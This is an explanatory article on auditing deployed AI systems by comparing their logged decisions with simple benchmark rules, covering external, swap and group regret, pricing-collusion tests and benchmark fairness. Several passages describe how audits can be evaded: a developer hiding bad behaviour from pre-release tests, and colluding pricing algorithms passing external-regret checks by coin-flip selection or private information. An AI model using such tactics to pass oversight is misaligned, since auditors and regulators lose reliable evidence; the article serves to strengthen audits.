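# Auditing deployed AI systems against simple benchmark policies

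## What is compared, and what a gap proves

An audit against simple benchmark policies compares the total results of a deployed AI system's past decisions with what a simple rule would have achieved on the same cases. If the rule would have done better by more than luck explains, the system has incurred avoidable losses. The audit requires the system's records but not its code. It suits systems that make many similar decisions whose outcomes can be scored, such as setting prices, routing customer requests, approving claims or dividing up a budget.

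The *system* is the deployed AI under audit, and the *operator* is whoever runs it and holds its records. These records, called the *log*, contain the facts of each case, the action the system took, the outcome and, if the operator kept them, the probabilities with which the system chose among its possible actions. The *payoff* is a number that scores an outcome, such as profit, or 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A *benchmark policy* is a rule short enough to write on a card, like "always approve". (This differs from the usual meaning of "benchmark" in AI research, which is a fixed set of test questions.) The auditor draws up a list of such rules, called the *benchmark class*, and picks the best one in *hindsight*, meaning after seeing how all the cases turned out. *Regret* is the average payoff per decision that this rule would have produced, minus the average the system produced.

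Suppose a system handles ten insurance claims and can either pay each claim at once (A) or send it for investigation (B). A is the right choice for seven claims and B for three. The system chooses A seven times and is right five times, and it chooses B three times and is right once, so it makes six correct decisions out of ten. Always choosing A would have been right seven times, and always choosing B three times. The system's regret relative to the better of these two rules is therefore 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 per decision.

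In symbols, let the log hold $T$ cases. Write $x_t$ for the facts of case $t$, $a_t$ for the system's action, $u_t(a)$ for the payoff that action $a$ would have brought in that case, and $B$ for the benchmark class. Then

$$R = \max_{b \in B} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_t(b(x_t)) - u_t(a_t) \,\big].$$

The second term in the bracket can be read directly from the log. The first is harder to determine because it includes payoffs of actions the system did not take, which many logs do not record. If the insurer paid a claim immediately, nobody may know what an investigation would have found.

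### The two verdicts are not symmetrical

Assuming for now that the auditor knows every payoff in the formula, a positive regret proves by example that the system could have done better, because the auditor can name a rule and show that it would have earned more. This proof doesn't require agreement on how good the system ought to be or what the best possible system would look like.

Zero regret proves much less. It shows only that the system did no worse than the rules on the list, which may all be poor. Suppose the system had got seven claims right instead of six, so that its regret against the two constant rules was zero. Suppose also that the three claims that needed investigation were the only three above $10,000. A rule with a single cut-off at $10,000 would then have got all ten right. The system would pass despite missing a pattern that a clerk might have spotted. Adding the cut-off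 rule to the list would raise its regret from 0 to 0.3 without any change to the system.

Hindsight can also make the benchmark look better than it is. If the right answers are ten flips of a fair coin, no rule is better than guessing. A system that guesses gets five right on average, but the better of "always A" and "always B" gets about 6.2, because the auditor chooses between them after seeing the flips. Average regret is then about 0.12 per decision, more than in the insurance example, and no one could have avoided it. Over ten thousand flips, it falls to about 0.004. So a gap of 0.1 over ten claims shows only that some rule did better in hindsight, which could easily be luck, while the same gap over ten thousand claims would be very hard to attribute to chance.

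### Savage, Hannan and the weather forecasters

*Auditing Marketing Budget Allocation with Hindsight Regret* (Pathak, Jeunen and Lambert, 2026) traces regret in this sense to the decision theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954, where it means the shortfall of a choice against the best choice available to someone who knows the true state of the world. Savage preferred to call it "loss" because "regret" sounded too emotional. It is a natural measure for a single decision, but applying it to each case in a long series demands perfect foresight. The insurance system would have to match a score of ten out of ten, and the resulting gap of 0.4 might show little more than that claims are hard to judge.

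The statistician James Hannan used a less demanding benchmark in a 1957 paper on repeated games. He compared a player's average result with what the best fixed action would have achieved against the opponent's actual moves. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes the kind of strategy he studied, in which the player at each stage uses a slightly smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past moves. Over a long enough run, the player's average regret against the best fixed action falls to zero or below.

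Hannan's player does not know in advance which rule will win, but still does about as well as the winner. This makes hindsight a fair standard, and not knowing in advance a weak excuse. Later researchers found algorithms with guarantees of this kind even for a learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took. A system whose regret stays high over a long log has therefore missed something that a known procedure achieves, at least where the list of actions is short and the log is long enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

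Few people noticed Hannan's work at first, which Gilliland and Ramamoorthi attribute partly to his cryptic style. In the 1990s, computer scientists who study online learning (algorithms that decide and learn one case at a time) rediscovered the same ideas. Their standard, as given in Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, is that an algorithm should do nearly as well against any opponent as the best fixed action in hindsight.

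Weather forecasters similarly score a forecast against *persistence*, the prediction that tomorrow will be like today, and against *climatology*, the long-run average for the place and date. A skill score is the share of the reference's error that the forecast removes, calculated as one minus the forecast's error divided by the reference's error. If climatology misses the temperature by 4 degrees on average and the forecaster by 3, the skill score is 0.25. A negative score means the forecast had a larger error than the reference. Forecasters usually choose the reference beforehand, so it is easier to beat than the best of several rules picked afterwards.

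Hannan served as an army meteorologist in the Second World War. He told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi that at one point the forecasts came from searching old records for days that matched the current one and predicting what had typically followed. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi identify some later strategies as unrecognised versions of Hannan's strategy, including a method for choosing among forecasters that Foster and Vohra published in 1993.

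### A regulator's test

In all of this, people used regret to judge or design their own strategies. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) turned it into a test that a regulator can apply to someone else's strategy. They worried that pricing algorithms that learn from sales data may settle on prices above the competitive level without the sellers communicating. American courts, however, look for an express agreement before they find liability. So they proposed checking separately whether each seller's prices were close to the most profitable response to the market it faced.

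Collusion shows up as regret because a colluding seller, though it earns more than a competing one, could earn still more by undercutting its rival. In an example of theirs, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit. Each buyer values each seller's good at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both prices are too high. Competing sellers end up at prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding ones might post 0.60 and 0.66. The first seller then makes about 0.160 per buyer under competition and 0.171 under collusion. But with the rival's price at 0.66, it would have made about 0.177 by charging 0.52. By keeping to the collusive price, it passes up 0.006 per buyer in every round that the arrangement lasts.

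The calculation holds the rival's price at 0.66, although a real rival would probably retaliate. For pricing, this is deliberate. A measure that gave the seller credit for fearing retaliation would excuse the conduct the regulator is looking for, and Hartline and colleagues regard learning algorithms built on such a measure as problematic for pricing. For other AI systems that reason does not apply, so the auditor has to check that the cases and everyone else's behaviour would have stayed roughly the same under the rule.

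Failing the test does not prove collusion, because a seller whose algorithm merely optimises badly will also fail, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) concede in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. They think this matters little, because good optimising algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no reasonable business purpose in using a poor one. That seems a sound reason for the law to hold firms to the standard, but it doesn't show why a firm failed to meet it.

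Passing proves only what the 2024 paper calls "plausible" non-collusion, meaning that the seller's prices would be reasonable given some cost the regulator considers possible and some belief about the market. The seller's actual costs may be lower than that.

Either verdict also applies to the record, not the algorithm that produced it. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller who flips a coin to decide whether to run a colluding algorithm or an honest one. If the honest one comes up, the log has low regret and the seller passes, even if the auditor has evidence of the coin flip. They argue that a test that uses only the data must pass this seller, and that judging outcomes rather than inner workings also suits the law. Such a verdict is less useful to an auditor who wants to know how an AI system will behave next year than to a regulator reviewing last year's prices.

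### How the audit differs from other checks

Testers usually examine an AI system before release, using inputs they have prepared. Hartline and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this method for pricing algorithms. These algorithms take in so many changing quantities that a tester can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and the live market may look nothing like the simulated one. Worse, a developer can hide bad behaviour from the test, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They also quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can reveal bugs but never establish that there are none. A deployment log avoids the first two problems because it consists of cases that actually arose. However, it becomes available only after the losses have occurred, and Dijkstra's point still applies because the log contains no information about cases that have not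 come up yet.

A comparison with perfect foresight is different again, and Pathak and colleagues show how much the choice of benchmark matters. They audited past marketing budgets by asking how much more a different split of the same money would have returned. One benchmark could change each item's spending by at most 20 percent from one period to the next, as a real planner might have to, while the other had no such limit. Across 64 combinations of portfolio and planning horizon, the restricted benchmark had at least an 80 percent probability of beating the actual budget in 20 percent of cases, with an average gain of about 8 percent in those cases. The unrestricted benchmark met the same threshold in 47 percent of cases, with an average gain of 14 percent. No planner bound by the limit could have achieved some of that extra gain.

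These benchmarks are optimised plans rather than rules simple enough to fit on a card, and the gains depend on curves that Pathak and colleagues fitted to past spending. They have not yet tested the method on data where the true answer is known. However, their reason for using regret applies to any system. Raw revenue reflects both the quality of a decision and the state of the market, whereas regret compares the decision with its alternative under the same market conditions.

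The audit also does not review individual decisions. In the insurance example, "always choose A" corrects two of the system's four mistakes, leaves the other two uncorrected, and gets one decision wrong that the system got right. A claimant cannot learn from a regret of 0.1 whether the insurer handled her claim properly, and a system with zero regret can still treat particular people badly.

### The steps of an audit

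The auditor first chooses the *measure*, which defines what counts as payoff and which kind of regret to compute. *External regret* compares the system with one fixed rule for all cases, while *swap regret* compares it with rules of the form "whenever the system chose a, choose b instead". The auditor then chooses the *benchmark* class, which is the list of rules to compare with the system. The auditor picks the winning rule in hindsight, but should write down the list before seeing any results so that the rules can't be chosen to produce a gap.

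The third step is to *estimate* the payoffs missing from the log. The pricing audit does this by using the recorded action probabilities to give more weight to the outcomes of prices that the seller rarely posted. The auditor can then *test* whether regret exceeds the regret threshold (the largest shortfall that the audit tolerates), allowing for error in the estimate.

The last step is to interpret the result, and there is no formula for that. "Always choose A" beat the insurance system by one claim in ten. But that policy means never investigating anything, and an insurer that adopted it would soon receive a different set of claims.

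## Which regret to measure

External regret and swap regret can lead to different conclusions about the same log, as can *group regret*, which allows the benchmark a separate rule for each group of cases. An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the numbers can therefore often determine the audit's conclusion.

### One rule for everything, or one correction per action

The formula for regret given earlier is external regret. Its simplest version uses only constant rules. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system, then

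$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_t(b) - u_t(a_t) \,\big].$$

Swap regret compares the system with a corrected version of itself. The correction is a table $\sigma$ that gives, for each action, the action to take instead (possibly the same one):

$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{\sigma : \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{A}} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_t(\sigma(a_t)) - u_t(a_t) \,\big].$$

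*From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) also discusses internal regret, a narrower measure that only considers replacing one action with another. Its example is "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". With $N$ actions, swap regret is at most $N$ times internal regret.

Swap regret looks hard to compute, because $N$ actions allow $N^N$ tables. For ten actions that is ten billion. But changing what happens to the cases where the system chose one action has no effect on the cases where it chose another, so the auditor can find the best replacement for each action separately:

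$$R_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \max_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t \,:\, a_t = a} \big[\, u_t(b) - u_t(a) \,\big].$$

With ten actions, there are now only a hundred sums to compute. Hartline and colleagues use the same split with the recorded action probabilities. If the system had a 20 percent chance of choosing $a$ in some case, that case counts 0.2 towards the sum for $a$, whichever action the system actually chose.

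No term in the outer sum can be negative, because the auditor can always leave an action as it is, so swap regret is never negative. It is also never below external regret, because "always choose b" is a table with the same entry in every row. External regret can be negative even when swap regret is positive, so it can hide gains the system would have made by replacing one action with another.

Suppose a system sorts 900 documents into three folders, A, B and C, and puts 300 in each.

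| Folder the system chose | Belong in A | Belong in B | Belong in C | Best replacement | Net gain in correct documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 0 | 60 | none | 0 |
| B | 60 | 240 | 0 | none | 0 |
| C | 0 | 210 | 90 | B | 120 |

The system files 570 documents correctly, or 63.3 percent. Folder B is the most common right answer, with 450 documents, so the best constant rule is right half the time. External regret is 0.500 − 0.633 = −0.133, and an auditor who stopped there would report that the system comfortably beats every rule on the list. Yet most of the documents in folder C belong in B. The rule "whenever the system chose C, choose B instead" corrects 210 mistakes and spoils 90 right answers, a gain of 13.3 percentage points. Swap regret is 0.133. (That the two figures have the same size is a coincidence.)

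External regret is an average over the whole log, so the good results for folders A and B outweigh the bad results for folder C. A positive value would have meant a worse problem, because the operator could get better results by switching the system off and putting everything in one folder. Swap regret detects systematic misuse of one action, which is usually easier to fix because the operator can keep the system and change what happens to one of its outputs.

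### Regret as a covariance

*Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) claims that regret against the best decision for average costs equals the covariance between the costs of the possible decisions and the decisions the system makes. (Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.) An auditor could then calculate regret from the log without searching for the best rule. The claim is almost never useful in that form, but a more general version in the same paper is correct.

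Let $c$ list the cost of every possible action in a case, and let $z$ mark the action taken, with a 1 for that action and 0 for the others. The cost incurred is $c \cdot z$. Write $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{z}$ for the averages over all cases, and $z^*$ for the best constant decision. It follows from the definition of covariance that

$$\text{regret} = \operatorname{Cov}(c, z) + \bar{c} \cdot (\bar{z} - z^*).$$

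In the document example, each misfiled document counts as a loss of 1. If the system had put 300 documents in each folder at random, it would have misfiled 66.7 percent of them. It actually misfiled 36.7 percent, so the covariance is 0.367 − 0.667 = −0.30. The remaining term is the extra loss from spreading documents evenly instead of putting them all in B, which is 0.667 − 0.500 = 0.167. The two terms add up to −0.133, the external regret found above.

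The shortcut drops the second term. Aldridge states the main theorem for any policy that depends only on the current state and costs, when costs are drawn independently from one distribution. But the proof also assumes that the system's average decision equals the best constant decision. A system that picks one folder per document can meet this assumption only by picking B every time, which makes regret and covariance both zero. Portfolios have the same problem. If one allocation has a strictly lower average cost than all others, a series of different allocations can't average out to it. So the plain identity is informative for an auditor only when several decisions tie for the lowest average cost.

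A further formula, for costs that depend on the previous period's costs, does not hold because its proof derives the full regret as the paper defines it and then subtracts another term.

The general version can help explain a result because it separates how well the system matches decisions to cases from whether it uses each action in sensible proportions. But it requires the cost of every action in every case. An auditor of a trading system can look these costs up in market prices, but an insurer's log doesn't contain them. A covariance of −0.30 also doesn't show that anything is wrong with folder C.

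### A colluding seller with private information

In pricing, a colluding seller can pass a test of external regret because external regret is an average. Hartline and colleagues show this with the two sellers from the earlier example, where buyers' values lie between 0 and 1 and the first seller's cost is 0.1. The rival again charges 0.66, but the first seller now has private information about whether a buyer values both goods at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

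A quarter of all buyers are in the low-value group, and none of them would pay the rival's price. Two in five of them value the first seller's good at 0.30 or more and buy it at that price. The seller makes 0.20 on each sale, which averages 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.020 over all buyers. At 0.66, the seller also sells to the 28.2 percent of all buyers who value its good above 0.66 and above the rival's. These sales have a margin of 0.56 and add 0.158, so the strategy earns about 0.178 per buyer.

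The best single price is still 0.52, which earns 0.177. External regret is slightly below zero, so the seller passes. But if the seller kept the 0.30 price and replaced 0.66 with 0.60, it would sell to 34.2 percent of buyers at the higher price instead of 28.2 percent, and its earnings would rise to about 0.191. The best replacement for 0.66 is again about 0.52, which would raise total earnings to 0.197. Swap regret is therefore 0.019 per buyer, or about 11 percent of what the seller earns.

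That 0.019 is also what the seller's external regret would have been if it had charged everyone 0.66. The seller's private information brought in 0.020 from other buyers, which cancels the loss under external regret but doesn't make the collusive price any more reasonable. Hartline and colleagues (2025) show that sellers charging high prices can pass an external-regret audit even when none of them has private information.

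Swap regret doesn't penalise sellers for using information honestly. A hotel in a business district that charges more on weekdays, when demand is higher, has zero swap regret as long as each price is the most profitable one for the days when the hotel charges it. Swap regret also doesn't penalise sellers for ignoring information. If the first seller charged everyone 0.52, its external and swap regret would both be zero, although it could earn 0.197 by treating low-value buyers separately. Hartline and colleagues accept this gap because a regulator can't know what a seller knew. Auditors of most other AI systems should not accept it, because ignoring relevant information that the system has is an avoidable mistake that the operator would want to know about.

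### Regret within groups of cases

To catch ignored facts, the auditor has to name them. Let $g$ be a group of cases defined by their facts, such as "claims above $10,000", let $T_g$ be the number of cases in it, and let $B$ again be the benchmark class. Group regret is

$$R_g = \max_{b \in B} \; \frac{1}{T_g} \sum_{t \,:\, x_t \in g} \big[\, u_t(b(x_t)) - u_t(a_t) \,\big].$$

Suppose another system puts all 900 documents in folder B. No constant rule beats it, and replacing its B answers with another folder wouldn't improve it, so its external and swap regret are zero. But if the 300 documents that belong in A are exactly the ones from one client, the system misfiles everything from that client, while the rule "always A" would file it all correctly. The group regret for that client is therefore 1, the highest possible value.

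Swap regret is a sum of group regrets, with the cases grouped by the system's own choices and each group's regret multiplied by its share of the log. Folder C, for example, holds 300 cases, one-third of the log, and the regret within it against constant rules is 0.4, so it contributes 0.133 to the swap regret. Blum and Mansour cover both measures in a single framework by giving every case a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights can also select a period of time. An auditor can also combine the two kinds of group, for example by examining one client's documents that the system put in folder C.

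How finely to divide the cases is a matter of judgement. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, point out that group regret lies between two extremes. With one group containing every case, it is ordinary external regret, which means little unless some single rule does well across all cases. With a separate group for every distinct set of facts, low regret requires the best action for each set, which no system could have learned if no set ever repeats.

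Much of the theory of group regret comes from work on fairness. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, call a decision rule unfair to a group if another available rule does significantly better for that group, and call the better rule a witness to the unfairness. This differs from the more common requirement that error rates be equal across groups. A hospital could equalise error rates by deliberately treating the majority worse, but this would increase the majority's regret. A group can also have no regret and still get much worse predictions than other groups, if no rule on the list would have served it better. An auditor interested in inequality therefore needs to measure it separately.

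Real groups overlap. A loan applicant may be both a woman and over sixty, and the best rule for women may give her a different decision from the best rule for people over sixty. Running a separate learning algorithm for each group therefore doesn't work, because someone has to decide which algorithm handles her case. Blum and Lykouris show that a single system can keep regret low in every group at once. They use an older technique called sleeping experts, in which each rule is "awake" only for members of its own group, and the algorithm learns to do nearly as well as each rule on the cases where that rule is awake. The bound on a group's average regret is proportional to $\sqrt{\log N / T_g}$, where $N$ is now the total number of rules and $T_g$ is the number of cases in the group, so a group four times as large has a bound half the size.

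The guarantee is weaker when feedback is one-sided, as when a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Blum and Lykouris give three versions of the guarantee for this setting. In one, the bound also grows with the total number of cases, so for a group of a thousand among a million applicants, it is about ten times looser than with full feedback.

Their negative result matters for how an auditor scores outcomes. If each group's score is the average of the share of qualified people refused and the share of unqualified people accepted, then sometimes no system can do well for every group. For example, suppose 100 applicants belong to both of two groups, half of them are qualified, and nobody can tell which half. The first group also contains 950 people who are obviously unqualified, and the second group 950 who are obviously qualified. For the first group, accepting the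 shared 100 gives an average error rate of 2.5 percent, and refusing them gives 50 percent, because they include all of that group's qualified members. For the second group, the figures are reversed. Whatever the system does with the shared applicants, even if it accepts half of them at random, at least one group has an average error rate of at least 26 percent.

If the auditor simply counts mistakes, the conflict disappears, because accepting the shared applicants causes 50 mistakes in each group and so does refusing them. An auditor who measures group regret should therefore use a payoff that gives a case the same weight in every group it belongs to. Otherwise a positive result may reflect a loss that no single system could have avoided.

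The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of facts used to define them. Ten yes-or-no facts about each person give 59,049 groups, because a group can require a yes, require a no, or leave the fact open. Deng and colleagues avoid checking each group by using an optimisation routine that searches for a group and a rule together. Their guarantees need some restriction on how the cases arise, since earlier work had proved that no computationally efficient method can succeed against every possible sequence of cases. An auditor could run a similar search over a finished log to find the group where the system falls furthest short. However, the worst of 59,049 groups will show a sizeable gap by luck alone, so the auditor would need to check the result on new cases.

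### Calibrated predictions leave nothing to swap

The pricing papers call swap regret "calibrated regret" because of a connection with forecasting. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other number she uses. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) studies players in a repeated game who make calibrated forecasts of each other's moves and choose the best action given the forecast. In the long run, such players have no profitable swap left.

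The following argument also applies to the document system. Whenever the system chose C, its forecast made C the best choice. The average of those forecasts also makes C the best choice, because expected payoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities. If the forecasts are calibrated, the outcomes in these cases match that average, so C was the best single choice for them and replacing it gains nothing. The same is true of every other action.

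An auditor can also reason backwards from positive swap regret to its cause. If the document system puts each document in the folder it considers most probable, it must have given C at least as high a probability as B for every document in folder C. But 30 percent of those documents belonged in C and 70 percent in B, so its average probability for one of the two folders must have been wrong by at least 20 percentage points. Positive swap regret in a system of this kind means that its probabilities are wrong or that it doesn't act on them properly. If the log contains the probabilities, the operator can find out which.

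Calibration over the whole log isn't enough to rule out swap regret. Foster and Vohra also need a fixed rule for breaking ties, and they give a counterexample without one. Two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Both forecast a 50 percent chance of heads in every round, so they are indifferent between the two sides, and both happen to show heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Heads comes up half the time, so both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the coins match in every round, and the loser could have won every time by showing the other side. To rule this out, the auditor has to check the forecasts' calibration separately for each action the system took.

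If no seller in a market has any swap regret, the sellers' prices form a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no seller can gain by departing from its prices, given whatever information those prices reflect. Blum and Mansour note that a similar result holds when regrets are small. For example, if each seller's average swap regret is at most 0.01, no seller can gain more than 0.01 per round by departing. A regulator who tests each seller in turn can therefore also learn whether the market as a whole is close to a correlated equilibrium.

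Known algorithms can meet these standards, which would otherwise be of little use. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated against any sequence of events, including one chosen by an opponent. Blum and Mansour then gave a general method for achieving low swap regret, which runs one copy of an ordinary low-external-regret algorithm for each action. The copy for C learns mainly from cases in which the combined system is likely to choose C, and ensures that no fixed alternative would have done much better in those cases. At each step, the method sets the system's probabilities so that drawing an action directly is equivalent to drawing a copy and taking the action it selects. The system's swap regret is then at most the sum of the copies' external regrets.

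### Systems with thousands of possible actions

The main objection to using swap regret in audits is that Blum and Mansour's recipe is slow when there are many actions. Suppose there are $N$ actions, payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the tolerated average regret is $\varepsilon$. Good algorithms meet that tolerance for external regret after roughly $\log N / \varepsilon^2$ decisions, while Blum and Mansour's bound for swap regret is roughly $N \log N / \varepsilon^2$. With a thousand actions and a tolerance of 0.2, ignoring constant factors, that means about 170 decisions against about 170,000. A system with a thousand actions could therefore fail a swap audit after ten thousand decisions, when the recipe isn't guaranteed to pass either. This weakens the case for hindsight as a fair standard, which rested on the existence of algorithms that meet it.

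For a long time it was unclear whether the factor of $N$ was necessary. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) showed that it is not, at least when the tolerance stays fixed. If an algorithm brings external regret down to $\varepsilon$ within $M$ rounds, their method converts it into one with swap regret of at most $\varepsilon + 1/d$ within $M^d$ rounds, for any whole number $d$. The number of actions matters only through $M$, which grows with the logarithm of that number. The method also works for some infinite sets of actions, where it was not known whether low swap regret was possible.

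This result is important in theory but of little practical help to an auditor. To reach 0.2 with a thousand actions, one could take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 10$. Then $M$ is about 690, and $M^d$ is about $10^{28}$ rounds, far more than the older method needs. The new method needs fewer rounds only if the number of actions is enormous or the tolerance very loose. Dagan and colleagues also prove that this is close to unavoidable. In the worst case, any algorithm needs either about $N / \varepsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, or a number that grows exponentially with a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Their faster method is also for learners whose payoff in each round is an average over a probability distribution. A learner that must commit to a single action, as most deployed systems do, still needs about $N / \varepsilon^2$ rounds. If the system's probabilities were recorded, an auditor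 can still score it on its average payoff, which is more forgiving.

The objection is right about guarantees but less convincing as a reason to drop the measure. The lower bounds describe sequences of cases built to defeat a learner that starts from nothing, while a document system handles ordinary documents after extensive training. The bounds also concern how fast a system can learn, but an auditor only has to score a log that already exists. The mistake in folder C would be just as clear if the system had three thousand folders, because the evidence for it is 300 documents and a net gain of 120.

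Luck does play a larger role when there are more actions. In the example of ten coin flips, a guesser had an average external regret of 0.12 that nobody could have avoided. If the guesser chooses A five times and B five times, average swap regret is 0.19, because the auditor now picks the better guess in hindsight twice, from five flips each time. Each further action leaves fewer cases per action. If a system never takes the same action twice, every case gets its own correction, and swap regret becomes a comparison with perfect foresight.

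A chatbot that writes its own replies rarely produces the same text twice, so the auditor has to sort its actions into a few types before computing anything. In customer service, the types might be granting a refund, refusing it and passing the case to a person. A rule like "whenever the system refused, pass the case to a person instead" then covers enough cases to test. However, a refusal with the wrong reason now counts as the same action as a refusal with the right one, so the auditor can't distinguish them by testing swaps between types.

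## Choosing the simple benchmark policies

Swap regret leaves the auditor few choices about benchmarks, because the system's own actions determine the possible replacements. For external and group regret, the auditor has to choose a list of rules, and the result depends heavily on that choice. *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)*, Roth's draft textbook on online learning, starts with constant policies. An audit usually needs other policies too, because each is good at exposing a different fault.

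| Benchmark policy | Example | What a loss to it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant action | Pay every claim at once | The system's distinctions between cases do more harm than good |
| Last value | Stock as many units as sold yesterday | The system is slow to follow changes, or sees patterns in noise |
| One threshold | Investigate claims above $10,000 | The system overlooks or misuses one obvious fact |
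| Short linear score | Count the warning signs and investigate if there are at least two | The system combines facts badly |
| Previous version | Last year's model | An update made decisions worse |
| Smaller model | A cheaper model with the same instructions | The extra expense buys nothing |
| Human default | What staff did before the system arrived | Automation made decisions worse |

The last three don't fit on a card, but they work as benchmarks as long as nobody changes them during the audit. To replay an old version or a smaller model, the auditor runs it on the logged cases and records its outputs. A trusted model's best attempts can also serve as a benchmark, mainly in the search for causes.

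Human staff are harder to replay, but an auditor can fit a simple formula to their past decisions and use it in their place. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies of this method in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one, researchers fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinical psychologists, and 26 of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps a person's general policy and drops the inconsistencies. A benchmark built this way may therefore set a higher standard than the staff met.

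### What makes a benchmark fair

A fair benchmark uses only information that was available at the time of each decision, though an auditor may use hindsight to choose between benchmarks. Breaches of this condition can be hard to spot. For example, Roth uses a series of cases in which two actions take turns losing 1 point while the other loses nothing (the first loss is only half a point). The rule "choose the action with the lowest total loss so far" always picks the action that is about to lose, so over 100 cases it loses 99.5 points, while the better fixed action loses 49.5. But if a programming error includes the current case in the running totals, the same rule loses nothing. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls this version "be the leader" and proves that it never does worse than the best fixed action. No one could use it in practice, because it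 needs to see the outcome before choosing.

The information available to a benchmark also affects how many policies it flags. *When Is Inaction a Mistake?* (2026) tests whether 50 trading policies, which a computer learned by trial and error, were wrong not to act. A benchmark with more information than the policies used flagged 49 of them, while one limited to the same information flagged 38. The first comparison is a reasonable test of the operator if the operator could have supplied the missing information, but only the second tests how well the system used the information it had.

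The benchmark must also work within the system's constraints. If an insurer can investigate only 50 claims a week, a rule that would send 80 for investigation is not a fair test of the system. A rule that sends the 50 largest claims each week would be a fair benchmark.

An auditor has to score the AI system and the simple policy with the same payoff. Suppose an operator sets a fraud detector to give one missed fraud the same weight as ten false alarms. The detector will raise many false alarms and may well be less accurate than a simple rule, although it did what the operator wanted. Dawes's critics similarly argued that he should have compared experts and formulas by how bad their mistakes were. He replied that they had not proposed any weighting of mistakes under which the experts would win. An auditor can avoid this dispute by writing down the payoff at the start.

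Finally, the auditor must fix the class of policies before seeing the outcomes. Otherwise the auditor can easily write a rule, such as "investigate claims filed on Tuesdays", that fits chance patterns in the log.

Where one decision affects the next, the auditor should also run the benchmark through the whole series. A trade, for example, may be profitable only if later trades follow it up. In the trading study, changing a single action and then letting the original policy continue reversed 99.3 percent of the advantage the policies seemed to have missed, but using the benchmark rule throughout improved all 50 policies.

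### Why perfect hindsight is the wrong standard

The best action in each case is a poor benchmark because it sets the highest score anyone could have earned, which can be far above what any real policy can expect. With fair coin tosses, a comparator that sees each toss before picking a side scores 100 percent, while no real policy can expect more than 50 percent. Every system therefore has a regret of about 0.5 per decision, however good it is and however long the log. Against the better of the two constant rules, as in the earlier coin example, a guesser's regret per decision shrinks towards zero as the log grows.

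Most real tasks are partly predictable, which makes the problem less obvious. Suppose half of all claims follow a pattern that a simple rule captures, and the other half are coin tosses. A system that has learned the pattern gets 75 percent right, and one that guesses every time gets 50 percent. Against perfect hindsight, their regrets are 0.25 and 0.5. Both look bad, and the auditor can't tell from these figures that the first system made no avoidable mistakes. Against the simple rule, their regrets are about 0 and 0.25, which correctly match the rate of avoidable mistakes each system made.

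### Why simple rules are hard to beat

A simple benchmark can be hard to beat. Dawes studied linear scores, which multiply each fact about a case by a weight and add up the results. He called a score "improper" if its weights were not fitted to the data, for instance if they were all equal. In one study, linear scores used three facts about graduate students to predict their teachers' later ratings. Scores with fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings of students outside the fitting sample (1 would be perfect). The correlation was 0.48 for scores with equal weights and 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements, though the committee's figure is based on only 23 students.

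Equal weights do well partly because the exact weights matter little once each fact counts in the right direction. If two facts are unrelated and equally variable, a score that counts the first one double correlates at 0.80 with a score that counts the second one double. Fitted weights also pick up noise from the sample. Dawes put the minimum for fitting at 15 to 20 cases per fact, and his examples broadly agree. With 90 students and 10 facts, equal weights did slightly better than fitted ones (0.60 against 0.57). With 861 psychiatric patients and 11 test scores, fitted weights did better (0.46 against 0.34).

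These scores still depend on expertise, because someone has to know which facts matter and whether each should raise or lower the score. Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the facts.

Investment gives a more extreme example. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of building a portfolio with putting an equal share into each asset. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal shares across seven datasets. *1/N*, their 2006 draft of the paper, shows why. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its variability. On one set of American stock data, the standard optimising method had a monthly ratio of 0.38 when it could use the whole record in hindsight. When it could use only past data, it had a ratio of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal shares.

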